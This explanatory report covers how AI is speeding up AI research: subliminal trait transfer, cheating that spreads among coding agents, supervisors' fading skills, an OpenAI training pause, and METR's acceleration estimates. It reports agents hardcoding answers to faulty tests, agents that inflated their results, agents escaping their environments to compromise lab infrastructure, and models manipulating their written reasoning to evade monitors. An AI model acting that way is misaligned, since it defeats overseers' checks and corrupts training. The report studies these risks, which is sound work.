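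Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to find by searching for the word. If the reward had slightly favoured answers that overstate their results, users would have had less reason to complain, and staff could not have measured the problem by counting a single word.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

OpenAI could filter out the goblins because they were visible in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also pass through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. Then they train a second model, the student, on those answers without showing it the instruction.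 When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cat.

In their explanation, Cloud and colleagues assume that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks. Training the student to pick those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to favour cats too. In a network with different weights, the same training would have a different effect.

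Later experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that an OLMo model's preference for cats went from 1.5% to 1.7% after it was trained on a Qwen model's numbers, a change that could be chance. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different small models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and received their training text in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of less than one point.

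Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a side effect of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar contrast with 25,800 lists of numbers. Students with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while students with all their weights trained named it 3% of the time. But these students could also acquire the preference when given far more data. Frontier developers have far more data, so the 3% result may not hold for their models.

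The hidden trait can even be a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated requests. After training on those answers, a student built on the same model became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. A student from another model family barely improved.

The risk for a lab depends on whether the old and new models share a starting point. A developer mostly removes that shared starting point if it pretrains a new network from scratch and gives it an old model's text, but keeps it if it distils several specialists into a student built on the same pretrained network. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, a method much like the one used to train DeepSeek's V4. Nobody could have found the trait by reading that text, because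 the teacher hadn't written any of it.

Filtering by content doesn't help much either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model's preference for dolphins passed to a student model through faithful paraphrases, even when the paraphrased text contradicted the preference. The paper suggests recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and blocks the transfer without making the student worse at its task. Most of this work tests preferences for animals because they are easy to measure, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way.

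### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another while they work, without any training. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, for example one that expected 13 when the right answer was 12. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In this example, an honest agent would fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent would write code that returned 13.

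When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents had already cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, mostly because of a sentence in their instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

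Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected", yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one then cheated. Vaid suggests that "accepted" works as a kind of permission, and that agents can also learn a working method from any cheat they see, which matters because no honest program could pass. Warnings helped more. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents said nothing, and 12% if they posted warnings.

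The 94% comes from one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Google DeepMind has seen cheating start without being planted, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). One of 100 agents working on a set of open problems found a way to exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the trick spread through their shared library and later through messages. Other agents objected, but Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop it.

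None of this shows that cheating passes from one model to the next. The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, so their cheating depended on what each agent could see. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had seen an empty record. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem given to the networks. A cheat could reach the next generation if a developer used accepted work as training data, since it would be labelled as a good example. Vaid leaves open whether this would make a model misaligned, but recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

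### Supervisors who get less practice

Somebody still has to notice faults such as deleted tables, and people usually learn to do this by writing and debugging code themselves. Supervising Claude takes coding skills that people may lose, or never acquire, because Claude does the coding. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision" in its 2025 study of its own staff.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the first group did particularly badly on debugging. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some of them spent a lot of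 time writing questions to the assistant.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it do everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Each group had only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so the second group may simply have been more interested in learning.

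In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited their files, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built better websites in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. With the agent, beginners' websites were also as accurate as experts', so a teacher or manager could no longer tell from the finished work who understood it.

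*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that, across controlled experiments, AI often improves the immediate result while leaving people's unaided ability no better, or worse. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills on a large scale. The two programming experiments were short and tested people on code they had only just encountered, so they are better evidence that a junior researcher may fail to acquire a skill than that a senior one will lose it.

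Some of Anthropic's staff reply that programmers have always given up old skills for new ones. Few now manage a computer's memory by hand, because programming languages do it for them. One engineer admitted that their skills were fading but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" New kinds of work are also appearing. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible. About 37% described work they couldn't do before, and 12% described new work such as directing agents and building tools for them.

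The comparison with programming languages is limited, because a language handles memory by the same rules every time, so programmers can safely forget how it works. An agent may write a correct program one day and a program that fakes a test result the next, and telling them apart still requires somebody who can read code. Choudhuri likewise found that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Yet the engineers' answers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggest that reading code is also becoming less central to their jobs. Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could solve it.

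### OpenAI's pause in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. eWeek connects the pause to the attack on Hugging Face, in which experimental agents had reached systems outside their intended environment.

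Other research continued. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on models of Astra's class went into testing the new safeguards. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

The agents got past their restrictions where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any damage to a new model's weights or training data, so this wasn't a fault passing from one generation to the next. But a lab that relies on such restrictions to protect its next model from its current ones has reason to check that they work.

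### Could a misaligned model shape its successor?

A model that writes training examples, grades answers and maintains the code can influence the next model in many ways. If it had aims of its own, it could give slightly better grades to answers that fit them, or leave a gap in a safety test. It might also do this without any plan, as the Nerdy reward did when it favoured answers that mentioned goblins. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could "compound" as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

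Whether a fault compounds depends on how fast it grows and how much of it the developers remove. In a simple model, a fault that starts at a rate m₀ reaches, after *n* generations,

m₀ × (g × (1 − c))^n

where *g* is the factor by which it grows in each generation and *c* is the share that checks remove. Suppose it affects one action in 10,000 and triples each time, roughly as "goblin" did after the launch of GPT-5.1. If checks remove half of it, it affects one action in about 170 after ten generations. If they remove three-quarters, it falls to about one in 180,000. Nobody knows either number for real misalignment, and *c* could fall as models get better at hiding what they do.

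The evidence supports parts of this argument. Subliminal learning could pass on a trait that people inspecting the data would miss, and the agents in Epoch AI's test knowingly inflated their results. But a fondness for cats is much simpler than a plan to influence one's successor, and none of these cases involved a model trying to pass on its aims. Developers can also stop traits from passing between generations by starting from a new network, mixing data from many sources and testing the result.

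Some academics think such warnings are overdone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't really see the cause for concern," and expects AI simply to keep progressing. That is a reasonable reply to predictions of an intelligence explosion, but inherited faults can spread without one, as the goblin problem did over a few ordinary product releases.

OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't safeguard. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a blunter essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. Pachocki warned that this is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning or complete complex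 tasks without it. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Pachocki also argues that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences. Kahn calls this argument circular. It would be less circular if people could check a model's safety research more easily than they could do the research themselves. The weak-to-strong project gives mixed support for that possibility, because its agents beat the researchers' score but also found ways to cheat the scoring.

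Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but this leaves open what it would do otherwise. OpenAI's pause in July shows that a company will sometimes stop part of its training without waiting for others, at least for two weeks and after an obvious incident. A fault that grows slightly with each generation might not cause such an incident until it was already common.

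## Why does faster work not bring equally faster progress?

If AI tools make a lab's researchers twice as productive, the lab will usually make less than twice as much progress. The tools speed up some steps of a project and leave others as slow as before. Researchers also need processors to test their ideas, and later improvements tend to take more work to find than earlier ones.

### The steps that stay slow

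AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, because everything else in the training run took as long as before. Computer scientists know this effect as Amdahl's law. If a job has several steps, and each takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

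The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Say a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast and the analysis three times as fast. The hours below are an illustration and don't come from any lab.

| Step | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 5 |
| Analysis | 20 | 6.7 |
| Waiting for compute | 25 | 25 |
| Deciding and communicating | 15 | 15 |
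| Total | 100 | 51.7 |

The project is now about 1.9 times as fast. Waiting for compute now takes up almost half of the time, up from a quarter, so speeding up coding further would help very little. If coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take 40 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast as it was originally.

AI can raise that limit by taking over other kinds of work. If it also halved the time spent deciding and communicating, the limit would rise to 3.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology both lets AI do more research per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

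Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps which haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. It has a backlog of code waiting for human review, and its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

The example assumes that the researcher works on one project at a time and always follows the same steps. In practice, she can start a second project while the first waits for processors. Her own work on each project has fallen from 75 hours to 26.7, so if she always has another project to work on while she waits, she can finish 2.8 times as many, although the total time each one takes has fallen only by about half. She can also drop a slow step, such as a weekly write-up that nobody reads, or run a smaller experiment, such as testing her idea on a model a tenth of the size.

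But 2.8 times as many projects of the same kind need 2.8 times as many experiments. If the company's processors were already busy, everyone waits longer to use them.

### Can more labour make up for too few processors?

A researcher who is short of processors can think longer before each run, choose her experiments more carefully or make them smaller. If this works almost as well as having more processors, labour and compute are good substitutes. But if her idea needs a large run however carefully she plans, they are complements, and more labour is of little use without more compute.

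Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will then use about σ% more compute per researcher. A common formula for the resulting research effort *F* is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

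| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, even if the lab has a million AI researchers. This is the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for a job in which AI speeds up half the work. When σ is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling. How much a lab with a fixed number of processors can gain from plentiful AI labour therefore depends on σ.

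### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what labs had bought. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and they looked at how much compute per employee rose in response.

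With compute counted in raw operations, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured by how many experiments near the size of the largest current models each lab could run. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more of these large experiments.

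The answers differ because operations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many operations, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were using compute in place of labour if it was getting cheaper, or that they couldn't do without the experiments they needed if those were getting more expensive.

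Which estimate to believe depends largely on how much a lab can learn about large models from small experiments. The researcher in the maths experiment needed only small models to learn that most of her gap came from extra data. She might still need a much larger run to find out whether the remaining difference matters for a frontier model.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a news report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute. This keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data, even though the second estimate depends on it. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed a lot. The first estimate is also fragile, falling from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated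 the price of compute differently.

Both later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This split is very different from one to three, although the two figures may define research compute differently. GovAI also considers it unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs.

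Labs could test this directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### From researcher uplift to AI progress

In some later estimates, the weights for labour and compute are simply plausible assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

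Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of another forum post, gives a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

The exponents are judgements and the formula assumes that σ is 1, so it gives only a rough estimate of what an uplift of 1.5 to 3 for research staff would achieve. With compute fixed, algorithmic progress would become 1.25 to 1.83 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of AI progress and the rest doesn't speed up, AI progress as a whole would be about 17–58% faster. A lower σ would reduce these gains.

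The same calculation can also start from the speed of progress and work back to labour productivity. AP (2026) reported an outside finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If more productive labour alone caused the doubling, labour would have had to become about five times as productive. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes the same general argument and cites a higher estimate of about tenfold by Ajeya Cotra of METR. The post is an appeal for government action, but its reasoning is sound if labour is the only thing that changed. If compute for experiments also began to grow faster, a smaller increase in labour productivity would be enough to explain the doubling.

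### Compute at Anthropic

Labs' supply of compute grows over time. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending triples each year. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

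AI labour also uses some of this compute. Agents need processors for their own reasoning as well as for their experiments, so a lab short of processors has to choose between more agents and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

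Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in capability had come mainly from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. Yet Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

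These statements are compatible, because finding a better algorithm can take far more compute than using it once. If a processor costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent more than $4 billion on R&D compute in half a year. Even at two or three times that price per run, the company could pay for several runs and have most of its R&D compute left for experiments, failed runs and agents.

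Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could keep speeding up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. If so, other developers may get less far than Anthropic with training runs of the same size.

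### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to reach the same capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute.

Outside estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold for pretraining, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. Over two years, a yearly gain of 3.5-fold would reduce the compute a model needs by a factor of 12, and a tenfold gain would reduce it by a factor of 100.

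Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much compute a model used and attribute to better algorithms any improvement that compute can't explain. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If a model used half as much compute as outsiders thought, its algorithms must have been twice as efficient as they thought. Correcting the estimates would raise the yearly rate of algorithmic progress only if the overestimates have been getting larger.

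Estimates based on pretraining alone also leave out improvements from later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model considerably without any change in its pretraining score.

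Whether algorithms dominated, as Kaplan claims, depends on which of these rates is used. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold, algorithms supply about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share rises to 54% if efficiency grows sixfold and 60% if it grows tenfold. Algorithms would dominate more clearly if training compute had recently grown more slowly, as Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest it did at that company.

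*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the algorithmic gains due to better data from those due to better model designs and training methods. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the two gains were mostly independent, together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a 1.9-fold gain each year.

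Patel and Han caution that their small models probably understate the value of better designs, which mainly made it possible to train much larger models without the process breaking down. Some algorithmic progress therefore only pays off with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic quality *A* and training compute *T*:

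C = min(A, T) × T

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 4 to 10 raises *C* from 40 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, changes nothing until the developer can afford a larger training run. A lab with many brilliant AI researchers could therefore have better algorithms than it could use. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have favoured ideas suited to large models because compute was growing so fast. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for other ideas and found them.

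### Later ideas cost more

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research. An AI team may get a large gain in a week by removing duplicate pages from its training text, but it can make that improvement only once.

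Some improvements also have a limit. If a kernel already uses half of a processor's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed, however many agents they have. Data filtering may have a limit too, since a lab can only select the best pages from a fixed collection so many times. Labs can move to new areas of research where the problems are easier, as they did with reinforcement learning.

For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled each year, and so has research effort, which includes people, agents and experiments. One simple rule that fits these figures is that each unit of effort adds the same amount of efficiency. Raising efficiency from 10 to 11 then takes as much work as raising it from 1 to 2, and doubling it from 10 takes ten times as much work as doubling it from 1.

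Suppose that new tools make all this research effort three times as productive overnight, and that the effort itself keeps tripling each year. Efficiency rises sevenfold in the first year instead of threefold. It rises 3.6-fold in the second year and 3.2-fold in the third, and soon the yearly rise is almost back to threefold. The lab ends up about a year ahead of where it would have been. To keep the faster pace, it would need tools that keep improving, or faster growth in the people and processors it puts into research.

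## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as they did before, at least on tasks with clear goals. AI is probably now the main cause, though the evidence for this is weaker and mostly secret. It is less clear whether other developers have sped up in the same way.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

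Some of the benchmark scores were for unreleased Anthropic models. A lab's releases are a poor record of its progress, because its staff may use a model for months before anyone else can. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could see when each model became available to most employees. METR didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that they include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

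METR's independence is therefore very important. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it needs companies' permission to see this kind of data, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

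It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors, but a doubling raised the question of whether the company had crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. In the method that Ho and colleagues described for Epoch AI's index, each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

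score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. Each step is the same gain in capability, though it adds fewer and fewer percentage points to the score. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores together, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both.

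They then plot each model's capability against its date and draw a line through the points. The slope of the line is the rate of progress, in points per year, and the acceleration is

slope after the change / slope before it

METR compared the slope of AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, since October 2025 with its earlier slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) puts the recent slope in METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If the slope rose by a factor of 1.9, which is METR's main estimate, it was previously about 15 points a year.

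| METR's estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. This assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. If a new model solves tasks that all its predecessors failed, the number of points it gains depends on how far apart the hard tasks are on the scale. Spacing them more widely makes recent progress look faster. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores can't show which is right.

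METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with those developers may understate Anthropic's real progress.

The acceleration also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace, which METR warns may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent slope would give an acceleration of only 1.45.

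Most of the METR team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that pace. The published numbers alone are good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence that its pace doubled. Readers who accept the doubling are relying on evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish.

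*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that we also don't know how much faster the models are improving at tasks that have no clear answer. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning the best models already solve nearly everything in them. METR's later study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

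### A steeper trend or a single jump

The index would also have risen quickly if Anthropic had made one exceptionally good model and then gone back to its old pace. Mythos, which Anthropic's staff were using by spring 2026, is the obvious candidate. Suppose the normal pace is 15 points a year and one such model adds another 14 points at once. The index would rise 29 points that year, just as it would if the pace had nearly doubled.

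Results from later models can distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in pace. In the six months after a single jump, the index would rise another 7.5 points, whereas at the faster pace it would rise 14.5. This is why METR's access to unreleased models was so useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump at Mythos could explain the results from the public models alone, but not those from the newer internal models. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

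A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after staff first had Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect their work. dprkay's best guess is that the acceleration was around 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

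With so few models, several lines will fit, and dprkay admits the pattern could be noise. The straight lines might also come partly from the benchmarks. People write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind, so scores may improve more smoothly than the underlying abilities.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without the recent help from AI. Anthropic's staff don't agree on how much AI contributes. Brinsa reports that McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

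METR is more confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute has kept growing, but no faster than before. The remaining possible causes are more or better researchers, new training methods and help from AI.

The interviews contain some evidence for each explanation. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring. A third, "researcher L", favours an explanation that Anthropic replaced with the words "redacted non-AI factor". In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

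METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the faster progress of late 2025, and the timing supports this. AI tools can speed up a model's development only if they are available during it. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive. With Greenblatt's proposed weights for labour and compute, that gain would have made overall progress only about 17% faster. Even if the staff underestimated the effect, AI is unlikely to have come close to doubling Anthropic's pace by October.

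For October 2026, the same formula gives a more awkward result. For AI to supply 80% of a doubling, researchers' labour would have had to become about four times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a higher number in three steps:

- Better algorithms are only one input to AI progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double it.
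- If labour and compute matter equally for finding algorithms, labour productivity has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase might be about tenfold.

The evidence on individual researchers better fits an uplift of 1.5 to 3 times, which would make progress at most about 58% faster. If that speedup is 80% of the total acceleration, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast overall, which is within METR's range but below its central estimate. The mismatch may arise because researchers at Anthropic gain more than outside trials and surveys suggest, or because AI's share is smaller than METR thinks. The weights in these formulas are also guesses, so the mismatch is a reason for caution but doesn't refute METR's estimate.

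In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues from the same result that if extra AI labour roughly doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of processors can't have been as severe a limit as some economists expected. This argument assumes that AI labour caused the acceleration. Davidson also thinks some of it came from progress becoming easier, because reinforcement learning gave developers a new way to improve their models. He adds that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

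METR found that AI so far mainly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The 80% figure therefore mostly reflects people working with AI tools. Anthropic's redactions include the reasoning behind the figure, so outsiders can check whether the figure is plausible but not how METR arrived at it.

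### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating that work rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

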